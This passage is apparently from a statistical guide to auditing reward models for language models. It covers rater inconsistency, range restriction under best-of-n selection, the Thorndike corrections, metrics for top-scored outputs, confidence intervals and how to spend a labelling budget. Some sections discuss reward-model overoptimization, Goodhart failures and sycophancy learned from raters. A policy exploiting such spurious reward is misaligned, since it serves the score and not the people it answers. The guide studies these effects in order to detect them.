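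*PluriHarms* (2026) is a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were. It has no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 17% of these comparisons, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

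They then measured each person's inconsistency by how much their ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, relative to how much they varied overall. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. In this dataset, the less consistent raters were therefore also more lenient on average, so their inconsistency was not neutral noise.

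The paper also reports that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts the average rating by 13 points. Both figures seem too high. The first comes from a simulation that drew five raters for each of 150 prompts. Using only consistent raters changed 17 verdicts (11%), and using only inconsistent raters changed 11. The reported figure apparently adds the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%, but only the 17 changes come from filtering out inconsistent raters. The 13 points are the gap between the average ratings of the consistent and inconsistent halves of the raters, so removing the inconsistent half would shift the overall average by about half as much.

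The measure of inconsistency is also questionable because the prompts range from harmless to dangerous, so a rater who carefully distinguishes them will give varied ratings within a theme and may look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

When raters have no preference, the effect on an audit depends on whether they answer arbitrarily or follow a common cue. Suppose a fifth of the ratings in the running example became arbitrary, with the same average and spread as the rest. The observed validity would fall from 0.50 to 0.40 and the reliability from 0.50 to 0.32, but the corrected validity would stay at 0.71. If those ratings instead all favoured the longer answer, they would add a shared bias.

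| What affects the ratings | Observed validity (r) | Reliability (rel) | Corrected validity (r/√rel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Falls | Falls | Stays the same |
| Bias that the reward model has learned | Usually rises | Rises | Too high for intended quality |
| Arbitrary answers without a preference | Falls | Falls | Stays the same |
| Answers without a preference that follow a common cue | Usually rises if the reward model follows it too | Rises | Too high for intended quality |
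| Genuine differences of value | Falls | Falls | Describes the population's average view only |

### Checking against a second criterion

Nutrition researchers have a similar problem when they test questionnaires about what people usually eat. They often compare the answers with people's detailed recall of the previous day's meals. *Measurement error adjustment in essential fatty acid intake* explains that someone who under-reports on the questionnaire may also under-report in the recall, which makes the questionnaire look more accurate than it is. Researchers therefore also use biomarkers, chemical traces of diet in the body, where suitable ones exist. The reference method can be noisy, but according to *Dietary assessment methods in epidemiological research*, its error must be independent of both true intake and the questionnaire's error.

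For a reward model, the second criterion could be ratings from experts who check every claim. Suppose experts grade the responses in the worked example without the bias, and their random error has a variance of 0.20 instead of 0.50. Two experts' ratings would then correlate at 0.67, compared with 0.50 for ordinary raters. If random error were the only problem, the reward model's correlation with the better ratings would rise to 0.58. Because of the bias, it falls to 0.39, and dividing that by √0.67 gives the correct value of 0.47. A lower correlation with more reliable raters therefore suggests shared bias, although it could also mean that the experts applied a different standard.

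Experts are expensive, and they can favor confident prose as much as anyone. It costs less to give ordinary raters more time and the means to look things up. Ghafouri and colleagues note that time pressure encourages snap judgments, which are probably more influenced by superficial cues. A few dozen careful second judgments can expose a large bias but will miss a small one.

Developers can also recruit auditors who did not supply the training data. This removes habits peculiar to the original group, such as a local reading of the guidelines. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also label the responses, because these people favour answers that match their own mistaken beliefs. If so, auditors should not rate responses to their own prompts. New raters do not protect against biases that nearly everyone has. A language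 model from another company is a poor substitute for new raters, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Repeated items detect unstable answers with little extra work. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing raters 5% to 8% of their items again, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. They also propose reworded versions for 10% to 15% of items, to see whether judgments depend on phrasing. Neither check detects a stable bias, because a rater who always prefers the longer answer will pass both. Both checks also miss raters who consistently misread the question. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can still be consistent.

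A developer can test directly for a particular bias by writing pairs of answers in which one has a planted flaw, such as a correct reply and a wrong one that flatters the user, or a concise answer and a padded version of it. If raters and the reward model both choose the flawed answer, they share the bias. This works only for biases the developer has thought of, and artificial flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones. The developer should analyse these pairs separately from the random sample, because including them would change the distribution of outputs to which the validity estimate applies.

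### When to model disagreement instead of correcting for it

Counting differences of taste as error makes sense if the reward model should predict the population's average view, but that average may not be what anyone wants. Suppose the population consists of two equally large groups whose average ratings have the same variance and correlate at 0.2. A reward model that predicted the overall average perfectly would have a true validity of 1, but it would correlate at only 0.77 with either group's average ratings. The corrected figure doesn't reflect this loss, and a developer could optimize the policy towards answers that satisfy neither group.

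*PluriHarms* gives some reason to think that disagreement between raters often has a structure worth modelling. Raters' education and experience of toxic behaviour, combined with the prompt's content, helped explain what they judged harmful. Methods that adapted to the individual rater predicted these judgments significantly better than methods that did not. Adapting would not have helped if the disagreement were pure noise.

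Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a developer should first check whether people have stable preferences to model. In their analysis of the same dataset, raters' traits explained almost none of their inconsistency. The two findings are compatible, since people can differ predictably from one another in how harmful they find something while each person's own judgment still varies unpredictably.

An audit can separate stable differences between people from changes of mind by collecting a second rating from the same person and one from a different person. If people's repeated ratings correlate at 0.80 and different people's ratings correlate at 0.50, about 30% of the variance comes from stable differences and 20% from changes of mind. The 30% still includes differences in how raters understood the instructions, which call for clearer instructions rather than a personalized reward model. Interviewing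 a few raters about how they reached their scores is a simple way to identify these differences. Where real differences in values remain, the developer can report validity for each group alongside the figure for the whole population.

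## Range restriction: audits of selected responses

The 200 responses in the running example are a random draw from the base policy, but developers often have ratings only for responses that passed a selection step. If a product uses best-of-n, its users see and rate only the highest-scoring of the n responses. If it withholds every response that scores below a cutoff, nobody rates the low scorers. After reinforcement learning, the developer may collect ratings only on the new policy's outputs, because those are what customers see. Audits like these can give a correlation far from 0.50 for the same reward model and raters.

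Psychologists call this range restriction. The sample varies less than the population it represents, which changes the correlation. Law schools face this problem when they check whether an admission test predicts first-year grades, because rejected applicants have no grades. Gross and Fleischman (1983) use this example in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*. *Direct Selection*, a textbook chapter, illustrates the effect with people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. Their scores on the two tests correlated at 0.66, but the correlation was 0.43 among people who scored above 1200 on the SAT.

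### Why a narrow slice lowers the correlation

In the running example, ratings on the seven-point scale rise by 0.75 points for each standard deviation of score, and individual ratings scatter around that line with a standard deviation of 1.30 points. Suppose raters grade only the top 10% of responses by score. If scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of scores in this group is 0.41 times that of all responses. The standard deviation of the predicted ratings then falls from 0.75 points to 0.31, while the scatter stays at 1.30. The correlation drops from 0.50 to 0.23, although neither the reward model nor the raters have changed.

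| Responses in the audit | SD of scores, relative to all outputs | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Winners of best-of-4 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Winners of best-of-64 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Top 10% by score | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Top 10% and bottom 10% by score | 1.80 | 0.72 |

An audit of best-of-n winners usually contains only one response per prompt, so it cannot measure within-prompt validity. A fixed score cutoff causes a related problem if easy prompts get higher scores, because most of the responses that pass will come from easy prompts.

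Reinforcement learning does not always narrow the range of scores. If the base policy's scores are normally distributed, multiplying each response's probability by e^(score/β) raises the mean without changing the spread, so range restriction would not explain a lower correlation after training. But if the score has a maximum, the scores of a policy trained against it will cluster near that maximum. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), language models graded solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. The grades from two Qwen models clustered near 10, while those from two GPT-OSS models covered most of the scale.

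### Thorndike's correction

Selection on the score alone changes how widely the scores vary, but not the line or the scatter around it. The spread of predicted ratings divided by the scatter equals r/√(1 − r²), so this quantity changes in proportion to the standard deviation of the scores. Let U be the standard deviation of scores among all outputs divided by their standard deviation in the slice. Then

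r(all)/√(1 − r(all)²) = U × r(slice)/√(1 − r(slice)²)

and solving for the correlation among all outputs gives

r(all) = U × r(slice) / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r(slice)²)

The result goes back to Karl Pearson in 1903. Psychologists call the formula Case 2, after its place in Robert Thorndike's 1949 textbook on personnel selection. For the top 10%, U is 1/0.41, or 2.43, and the formula corrects 0.23 back to 0.50. In the SAT example, U is 1.95, and the formula corrects 0.43 to 0.68, close to the actual 0.66.

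Calculating U requires no human labels. The developer can draw a few thousand fresh responses from the base policy, score them, and compare their standard deviation with that of the audited responses. Brown, Oswald and Converse (2017) point out in *Estimating Operational Validity Under Incidental Range Restriction* that the correction makes the estimate less certain. If the top slice happened to give a correlation of 0.18 or 0.28 instead of 0.23, the corrected figure would be 0.41 or 0.58.

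### Audits that widen the range

Range enhancement is the opposite problem. A developer who wants clear-cut labels might have people rate only the top and bottom 10% of responses by score. The expected correlation rises to 0.72. The raters also appear more reliable, at 0.68 instead of 0.50, because the rated responses differ more in quality. Dividing 0.72 by √0.68 gives a corrected validity of 0.87 for a reward model whose true validity is 0.71.

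Thorndike's formula also works in this direction. With U = 1/1.80, it turns 0.72 back into 0.50. If the developer chose the extremes by human rating instead of score, the same formula applies with the standard deviations of the ratings.

The formula cannot correct for responses that the base policy would never give. Examples include Landesberg's deliberately unhelpful answers, which raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, and the flawed responses in many benchmarks. Such responses lie outside the base policy's distribution rather than at its extremes, and the line that relates scores to ratings may be different for them. The developer should leave them out of the calculation.

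### Which correction comes first

Selection changes the reliability of ratings as well as the correlation. Among the top 10% of outputs by reward model score, true scores vary less than usual, but rater error is just as large. If ratings of all outputs have a variance of 1, of which 0.50 is error, ratings in the top 10% have a variance of 0.79, of which 0.50 is still error. Reliability therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.29/0.79, or 0.37.

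A developer who corrects for both rater noise and range restriction has to match the reliability to the order of the corrections:

| Order | With reliability in the slice (0.37) | With reliability among all outputs (0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Rater noise first, then range | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Range first, then rater noise | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Correcting for rater noise first means dividing 0.23 by √0.37, which gives 0.38, the true validity within the slice. Thorndike's formula then corrects for range and gives 0.71. Correcting for range first gives 0.50, the observed validity among all outputs, so the noise correction must then use the reliability among all outputs. Brown and colleagues prove that the two correct routes always give the same answer. Of the two mistakes, dividing 0.50 by √0.37 to get 0.82 is the more dangerous, because it makes the reward model look better than it is.

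The following formula converts one reliability into the other:

rel(all) = 1 − (1 − rel(slice)) / (1 + (U² − 1) × r(slice)²)

The simplest plan is to collect second ratings on the audited responses, correct for rater noise, and then correct for range restriction. A developer who instead takes the reliability estimate from an earlier random audit should correct for range restriction first.

### Selection by something other than the score

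Thorndike's Case 2 assumes that the reward model's scores determined which responses the raters saw, but often something else did. Suppose an older reward model picked the top 10% of responses, and the developer now wants to audit its replacement. The two models' scores correlate at 0.70 across all responses, and each correlates at 0.50 with ratings.

*Indirect Selection*, from the same textbook as the SAT example, gives a formula for how much such selection narrows the new model's scores:

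SD of new scores in the slice, relative to all outputs = √(1 − c²(1 − u²))

Here c is the correlation between the two models' scores among all outputs, and u is the older model's ratio, 0.41. With c = 0.70, the new scores keep 77% of their standard deviation. They would keep 89% with c = 0.50 and 57% with c = 0.90.

In this audit the new model's scores would correlate at 0.31 with ratings. Case 2 raises that only to 0.38, because it takes account of the narrower scores but not of the older model's separate effect on quality. Thorndike's Case 3 includes that effect:

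r(all) = (r + ab(U² − 1)) / √((1 + a²(U² − 1)) × (1 + b²(U² − 1)))

In this formula, r is the new model's correlation with ratings, a is the correlation between the two models' scores, and b is the older model's correlation with ratings, all within the slice. U now refers to the older model's scores. In the example, a is 0.37 and b is 0.23, and the formula gives 0.50.

Developers can easily use the wrong value for a. Both models can score any number of responses, so the correlation of 0.70 among all outputs is easy to compute, but using it in place of 0.37 gives 0.53. Brown and colleagues warn of this overcorrection in hiring studies. They also show that a developer who corrects for rater noise first must correct b as well as r. In the example, correcting only r gives a final validity of 0.64 instead of 0.71.

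Employers can rarely use Case 3, because hiring also depends on interviews, references and hunches that nobody recorded as numbers. Le and Schmidt (2006) tested a newer method, now called Case 4, in *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*. It needs no record of how applicants were selected, but it assumes that selection affected job performance only through the trait the test measures. In their simulations, it was more accurate than Case 2, even when that assumption was false. *Revisiting Case IV* argues that nobody can test the assumption and that earlier simulations missed much of the bias.

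Case 4 would not help in the example, because it also gives 0.38. It differs from Case 2 by allowing for the test's measurement error, but the two methods agree for a reward model with fixed weights, which gives the same response the same score every time. The assumption fails here because the older model's scores contain information about quality that the new model's scores lack. A developer who kept the older scores should use Case 3. If an editor chose the responses by unrecorded judgment, a fresh random sample is safer than any correction.

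### The dispute over overcorrection

Correcting for range restriction with the wrong U can do more harm than leaving it uncorrected. If a developer mistook the random audit for one of the top 10% and applied U = 2.43, the correlation of 0.50 would become 0.81. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that their field had made a milder version of this mistake for decades. Their revised validities for most hiring methods are 0.10 to 0.20 lower than earlier estimates. The validity of general mental ability tests fell from 0.51 to 0.31, while that of structured interviews fell from 0.51 to 0.42 and ranked highest.

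Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain the reasoning in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. To calculate U, a researcher needs the spread of test scores among both applicants and employees. Only studies that tested applicants have both, and the restriction in them can be severe. About 80% of validity studies instead tested current employees, who had almost never been hired on the basis of that test. Sackett and colleagues calculate that restriction in these studies is usually small, but earlier reviews had applied the large corrections from applicant studies to them too. When U is unknown, Sackett and colleagues recommend leaving the correlation uncorrected and saying that it is probably too low.

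*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) disputes the claim that restriction is usually small. Restriction is severe if the new test correlates strongly with whatever decided the hiring and employers hired only a small share of applicants. The paper argues that such strong correlations are plausible and that hiring 30% of applicants or fewer is not extreme. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) adds that missing information about restriction does not mean there was none. Leaving the correlation uncorrected means assuming that U is exactly 1 for every test and every employer. The paper also cites older reviews in which the two kinds of study produced similar observed validities, which would be surprising if only one kind had severe restriction.

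In their reply, *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (2023), Sackett and colleagues endorse correction when the necessary information exists and say that the settings their critics describe are uncommon. Schoen, in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions* (2023), calls the use of corrected validities in hiring dubious in general.

Both sides accept the formulas but disagree about what to assume when the applicants' scores are missing. A developer who still has the base policy can avoid that assumption, because they can easily generate and score the missing "applicants". Borrowing U from another reward model or product would repeat the mistake that Sackett and colleagues describe. A developer also should not infer U from the share of responses that passed, because the value of 2.43 for the top 10% assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and the actual scores may not.

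### When the line bends at the top

Thorndike's formulas also assume that ratings follow a straight line as scores rise and scatter equally around it at every score. Gross and Fleischman tested what happens when these assumptions fail and when the test was not the only basis for selection. They used test records of 913 schoolchildren to build six data sets, each with a bent line, unequal scatter or both. The corrected correlation was off by at most 14% when the simulated selection kept 90% of the children, and by at most 21% when it kept 80%. When it kept 70%, some errors reached 37%. An audit of the top 10% is far more selective than any of these simulated selections.

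The direction of the error depended on the shape of the data. In one data set, the regression line became steeper and the scatter smaller towards the top of the range. The correction formula overestimated the correlation for the whole group by so much that the uncorrected correlation was nearly always closer to the truth. In the two data sets where the line flattened towards the top, the formula underestimated the correlation for the whole group.

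If the relationship between a reward model's scores and human judgment is linear, higher scores keep predicting better outputs across the whole range. Under overoptimization, they stop doing so. A developer who attributes a low correlation among top outputs to range restriction has therefore assumed that higher scores still predict better outputs there, which is the most important thing to check. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes how linearity can fail. It divides a reward into a true part and a spurious part, and optimization can move a policy towards outputs that are high only in the spurious part.

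A random audit will barely detect a failure confined to the highest-scoring outputs. Suppose ratings in the running example rise with score as before up to the 90th percentile and then stay flat. The correlation within the top 10% is then 0, so the reward model is useless for choosing among those outputs, yet the correlation across all outputs falls only from 0.50 to 0.46. If ratings instead fell beyond the 90th percentile as fast as they had risen before it, the correlation would be −0.23 within the top 10% but still 0.41 overall.

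Reward model errors whose spread varies with quality can do similar damage, even if they average zero at every level of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives an example in which true quality follows a bell curve. The reward model scores very good and very bad outputs exactly, but for outputs within one standard deviation of average quality it adds a random error with twice that standard deviation. Scores and true quality then correlate at 0.52. The top 37% of outputs by score are on average 0.74 standard deviations better than the mean, but the top 5% are only 0.34 better, because most of them are ordinary outputs with large positive errors. At cutoffs that very few outputs pass, the advantage eventually climbs back towards 1 standard deviation, rather than shrinking to zero as the paper states.

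A developer can distinguish range restriction from real failure by rating both a random sample and some top-scored responses. If the correlation is 0.50 in the random sample, range restriction alone would lower it to 0.23 in the top 10%, so a correlation near zero there suggests real failure. Comparing slopes is more direct. Oh and colleagues note that selecting on the score itself leaves the regression slope unchanged, so if the relationship is linear, ratings in the top group should still rise by 0.75 points per standard deviation of score (measured among all outputs).

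### Agreement at different score levels

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often a rubric-based reward agreed with GPT-4.1's own choices between two responses. For the rubrics, GPT-4.1 wrote a list of criteria for each prompt, and a smaller model checked which criteria a response met. On 1,000 prompts, the rubric scores agreed with GPT-4.1's choices 66.2% of the time for pairs of responses from a weaker model and 40.3% of the time for pairs from a stronger model.

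Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors, and two strong responses often meet the same criteria, so a figure of 40.3% does not mean that the rubrics did worse than guessing. Range restriction may also explain part of the drop, since good responses are probably closer together in quality. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and served as the standard, so the results don't directly measure agreement with people.

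The same experiment suggests that agreement among strong responses matters more for training. Zhang and colleagues improved the rubrics by showing GPT-4.1 a pair of responses and asking it for criteria that distinguish them.

| Examples used to refine the rubric | Agreement on strong pairs | Agreement on weak pairs | Trained policy's win rate, general prompts | Trained policy's win rate, health prompts |
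|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% |
| One pair of good responses | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% |
| One pair of excellent responses | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% |
| Four pairs of excellent responses | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% |

The second and third rows are the most informative. The rubrics from the excellent pair agreed less on weak responses and more on strong ones, and the policy trained with them was better. The other rubrics would have scored higher in an ordinary audit of the weaker model's outputs.

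Language models that grade on a fixed scale have particular trouble telling responses apart near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), several models graded responses from 1 to 10. The responses that people had preferred nearly always got high grades, often above 8, but the rejected ones scored only slightly lower, and two of the models gave them averages between 7 and 8. When the models graded the same response ten times, at least one grade in five differed from the most frequent one. This noise matters little when comparing a response that scores 3 with one that scores 9, but it can decide the order of responses that all score about 8.

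Scatter also varies with the score level. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models from five families grade emotional-support conversations. The graders disagreed most about conversations with middling scores, and the researchers attribute this to conversations whose quality is open to debate. The scale itself probably contributes, because an average close to 1 or 10 leaves little room for disagreement. The graders here were models, but human ratings on a seven-point scale also have little room to differ near either end. Smaller scatter at the top is one of the two features that made the correction overshoot in Gross and Fleischman's data.

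### Measuring the quality of top-scored responses

A developer can estimate how good the top-scored responses are by having people rate them and averaging the ratings. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) turned this into a metric called RETA in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*. For a chosen fraction η, RETA is the average quality of the responses that the reward model scores in the top η for their prompt, divided by the average quality of all responses to that prompt. A reward model that scored at random would get 1.

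This measure does not assume a linear relationship or equal scatter. It also needs no correction for attenuation, because random rating errors average out. Biases that the raters share with the reward model can still distort it.

In the running example, the average rating is 4, and the top 10% by score should average 5.32. If the developer could select by true score, the top 10% would average 5.86. The reward model achieves 71% of the possible improvement, which equals its true validity. The two figures match whenever the average rating rises linearly with score and all the variables are normally distributed. RETA also shows when the relationship is not linear. If it is linear, the top 1% by score would average 6.00. If ratings stopped rising at the 90th percentile, the top 10% and the top 1% would both average 4.96. A few dozen ratings of the top 1% would be enough to distinguish 6.00 from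 4.96.

The ratio depends on where the rating scale starts. An average of 5.32 against 4 gives a RETA of 1.33, but if the same seven-point scale ran from 0 to 6, the RETA would be 1.44. Reporting the improvement in points, or as a share of the possible improvement, avoids this dependence.

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark with 100 prompts and 256 responses to each from an older language model, Llama 2. They had GPT-4 grade the quality of each response ten times and averaged the scores, which cost about $200 in total. They labelled every response because they wanted to test many reward models on the same set. A developer with a single reward model could label only the responses that model scored highest and a random sample for comparison.

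To estimate RETA, they repeatedly drew subsets of roughly 120 to 200 responses per prompt and averaged the results. They prefer this to the usual best-of-n curve, which tracks the quality of the top-scored response as n grows, because that curve was unstable in their data. Tracking the second-highest-scored response instead gave very different results for the same reward models.

At η = 1/4, selecting by GPT-4's own scores gave a RETA of 1.184. The best of the ten reward models, Starling-7B, reached 1.063, about a third of the possible improvement. RAFT-3B reached only 1.036, even though it had the highest accuracy on a standard set of human preferences, 83%, more than eight points above the next model. Chen and colleagues suspect that RAFT-3B had seen the test data during training.

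The ranking of reward models also changed with η. Deberta-0.3B beat Starling-7B when selecting more than the top third of responses but did worse under stricter selection. For Deberta-0.3B and at least two others, the average quality of the selected responses started to fall as η approached zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that users of such a model select from the fraction where quality peaks instead of taking the top-scored response. Estimates for very small fractions are noisy, so some of these declines may be due to chance. GPT-4 also supplied all the quality scores, so a decline could reflect GPT-4's errors in judging the best responses.

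## Sample size, confidence intervals and how to spend the labels

Chance affects the running example's corrected validity of 0.71 through both the 200 responses used to estimate the correlation and the 60 responses rated a second time to estimate the reliability. A 95% confidence interval shows how far off an estimate could plausibly be. If the audit were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.

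### The Fisher interval for a correlation

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so a high estimate has more room to be wrong in one direction than in the other. The statistician Ronald Fisher dealt with this by transforming the correlation:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

For normally distributed data, z has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 1/√(N − 3), whatever the correlation is. The developer goes 1.96 standard errors either side of z and converts both ends back into correlations. For r = 0.50 and N = 200, z is 0.549 and its standard error is 0.071, so the ends are 0.410 and 0.689, which convert to correlations of 0.39 and 0.60.

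| Responses (N) | r = 0.30 | r = 0.50 | r = 0.70 | r = 0.50, corrected with a known reliability of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 to 0.53 | 0.26 to 0.68 | 0.52 to 0.82 | 0.36 to 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.11 to 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.63 | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.48 to 0.90 |
| 200 | 0.17 to 0.42 | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.62 to 0.76 | 0.55 to 0.84 |
| 500 | 0.22 to 0.38 | 0.43 to 0.56 | 0.65 to 0.74 | 0.61 to 0.80 |

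Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many responses. With 50 responses, the corrected interval is consistent with anything from a weak reward model to a nearly perfect one.

Ratings on a seven-point scale are not normally distributed, so Fisher intervals may somewhat understate the real uncertainty. In simulations with discrete data and a true correlation of 0.25, *The Assessment of Performance of Correlation Estimates in Discrete Bivariate Distributions* (2015) found that Fisher intervals from samples of 100 contained the true value 91.5% of the time instead of 95%. None of the seven bootstrap methods tested did better. Fisher's z is also slightly too large on average. *Underestimation of Pearson's product moment correlation statistic* gives a correction by Harold Hotelling, but at N = 200 it only lowers a correlation of 0.50 to 0.498.

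The formula also assumes that the responses are independent. If the 200 responses are four answers to each of 50 prompts, and the developer subtracts each prompt's averages to measure within-prompt validity, only about 150 independent observations remain.

Two reward models can differ detectably even when their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose a second model's scores correlate at 0.40 with the same 200 ratings and at 0.70 with the first model's scores. The Fisher intervals overlap, at 0.39 to 0.60 for the first model and 0.28 to 0.51 for the second. But the interval for the difference between the correlations is about 0.01 to 0.19. Both correlations share the same responses and rating errors, so much of the chance variation cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

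### Adding the uncertainty in the reliability

The reliability of 0.50 comes from only 60 pairs of ratings, and its Fisher interval is 0.28 to 0.67. Even if the observed correlation were exactly 0.50, the corrected validity could range from 0.61 (at a reliability of 0.67) to 0.94 (at a reliability of 0.28).

Common methods ignore uncertainty in the reliabilities. According to *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019), the most important interval for corrected correlations treats the reliabilities as known. That interval comes from a textbook by John Hunter and Frank Schmidt. A bootstrap method published in 2012 also treats them as known. In the running example, doing so gives an interval of 0.55 to 0.84, which is too narrow.

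A simple formula combines both sources of error. If the two estimates are independent,

(SE of ρ / ρ)² = (SE of r / r)² + ¼ × (SE of rel / rel)²

where SE is the standard error. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* derives a more general version that also allows for noise in the other variable. In the running example, the standard errors of r and rel are 0.053 and 0.099. They contribute relative errors of 11% and 10%, which combine to 15%, so the corrected validity has a standard error of about 0.10. The 60 second ratings add almost as much uncertainty as the sampling of the 200 responses.

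This slightly overstates the error, because the two estimates share 60 first ratings. If those ratings are unusually noisy, both r and rel come out too low, and the errors partly cancel when the developer divides r by √rel. For normally distributed data, the overlap reduces the standard error to 0.09.

A bootstrap accounts for the overlap automatically. The developer draws 200 responses with replacement from the audit sample, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each response keeps its score and all its ratings. The developer recalculates r, rel and r/√rel, repeats this several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Resampling the 60 double-rated responses and the other 140 separately helps by keeping the number of second ratings fixed. If the audit has several responses per prompt, the developer should resample whole prompts.

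In the running example, the combined interval is roughly 0.55 to 0.95. Its lower end is almost the same as it would be if the reliability were known, but its upper end is much higher. This is because underestimating the reliability raises the corrected validity more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

Bootstrap confidence intervals can be too narrow when samples are small. In simulations of AI evaluations, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that most bootstrap intervals were too narrow and advises against using them with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo tested averages and differences between averages, not corrected correlations, but a sample of only 60 pairs of ratings warrants the same caution. Moss offers a deliberately conservative method whose intervals contain the true value far more often than those from the usual methods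 when samples are small.

A Bayesian model is another option. It starts with a prior, which is a distribution over the plausible values of the true validity ρ and the reliability rel before the audit. In the model, a score and a rating correlate at ρ√rel, and two ratings of the same response correlate at rel. Updating the prior with the audit data favors the combinations of ρ and rel that fit those data. The model also compares the second ratings with the scores, which the simple calculation does not, and this would reduce the standard error in the running example from about 0.09 to 0.08. Earlier audits with the same raters and similar outputs can supply a prior for the reliability. With little data the answer depends heavily on the prior, so the developer should try more than one.

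### Corrected values above 1

Small audits can easily produce a corrected validity above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. If 50 responses give a correlation of 0.60 and second ratings of 15 of them give a reliability of 0.30, the corrected validity is 0.60/√0.30, or 1.10. Even if the true validity were 0.71 and the true reliability 0.50, an audit of this size would produce a value above 1 more than one time in ten.

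A value above 1 is not evidence that the reward model is nearly perfect. The developer should first check that the reliability and the correlation apply to the same kind of ratings. If the calculation is right, the usual remedy is to collect more second ratings. Until then, the developer can report the raw result with its interval and cut the interval off at 1, which leaves the lower end unchanged.

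If the developer later averages several audits, replacing 1.10 with 1.00 makes the average too low, because it reduces overestimates without raising underestimates. A Bayesian model never gives a validity above 1, but in an audit this small its estimate may depend more on the prior than on the data.

### More responses or more ratings per response

Suppose the developer can afford B ratings in total and collects k ratings for each of B/k responses. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average rating, rel_k. The scores correlate with that average at ρ√rel_k, and the standard error of a correlation is about one minus its square, divided by the square root of the number of responses. If the reliability is known, dividing by √rel_k gives the standard error of the corrected validity:

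SE of ρ ≈ (1 − ρ² × rel_k) × √(k / (B × rel_k))

Extra ratings per response have two opposing effects. They make the first factor smaller, because less rater noise blurs the relationship. They make the second factor larger, because the developer can afford fewer responses, and the rise in rel_k doesn't make up for this. The running example used 260 ratings, and with a reliability of 0.50 the formula gives these standard errors:

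| True validity | 260 responses, one rating each | 130 responses, two each | 65 responses, four each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.084 | 0.101 | 0.129 |
| 0.71 | 0.066 | 0.072 | 0.083 |
| 0.90 | 0.052 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.043 | 0.039 |

For a weak or moderate reward model, rating more responses once each gives a more precise estimate than rating fewer responses twice. Most of the uncertainty comes from which responses are in the sample, and a second rating of the same response does little to reduce it. If the reward model follows true scores very closely, most of the remaining scatter is rater noise, which averaging reduces. Two ratings per response become better once validity reaches about 0.84 if reliability is 0.50, or about 0.76 if reliability is 0.20.

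The advantage of single ratings depends on already knowing the reliability. An audit with only single ratings can't estimate it, and one with very few second ratings estimates it poorly. If the developer divided the 260 ratings into 240 first ratings and 20 second ratings, the standard error of the corrected validity would be about 0.13. The running example's split of 200 and 60 gives 0.09. Rating 130 responses twice each, and correlating the scores with the average ratings, gives 0.07. That is nearly as precise as 260 single ratings with a known reliability, so the developer would have done better to collect more second ratings.

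Second ratings are harder to justify when the developer only wants to know which of two models is better. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved that, for two binary classifiers and a large enough budget, collecting one label per item identifies the better classifier more often than taking a majority vote on fewer items. One label per item was also consistently best in their numerical comparisons, which covered nearly five billion combinations of settings, including small budgets.

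If each item gets three labels and each rater is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. This makes the expected gap between the classifiers' measured accuracies 1.32 times as large as with one label per item, and the factor can never exceed 1.5. Using the labels on three times as many items instead reduces the chance error by a factor of √3, or 1.73, which helps more. The same reasoning should apply to choosing between two reward models by their pairwise accuracy.

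Dorner and Hardt list some exceptions. A majority vote can be better if raters' errors systematically favour the worse classifier, if voting improves the labels mainly on items where this helps the better classifier, or if unlabelled items are expensive. The last exception rarely matters in an audit, since the base policy can generate new responses cheaply. The first could matter if only one of two reward models has learned the raters' biases.

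### Sampling by score and reweighting

A random sample of 200 responses contains about 20 from the top 10% by score, the part of the range that matters most for optimization. The developer can rate more of these by dividing the responses into strata (groups) by score and drawing a random sample from each. In the running example, if the developer rates 100 responses from the top 10% and 100 from the rest, the standard error of the average rating in the top group falls from 0.30 to 0.13 points. The standard error of the overall average rises from 0.11 to 0.13, because fewer labels go to the other 90%.

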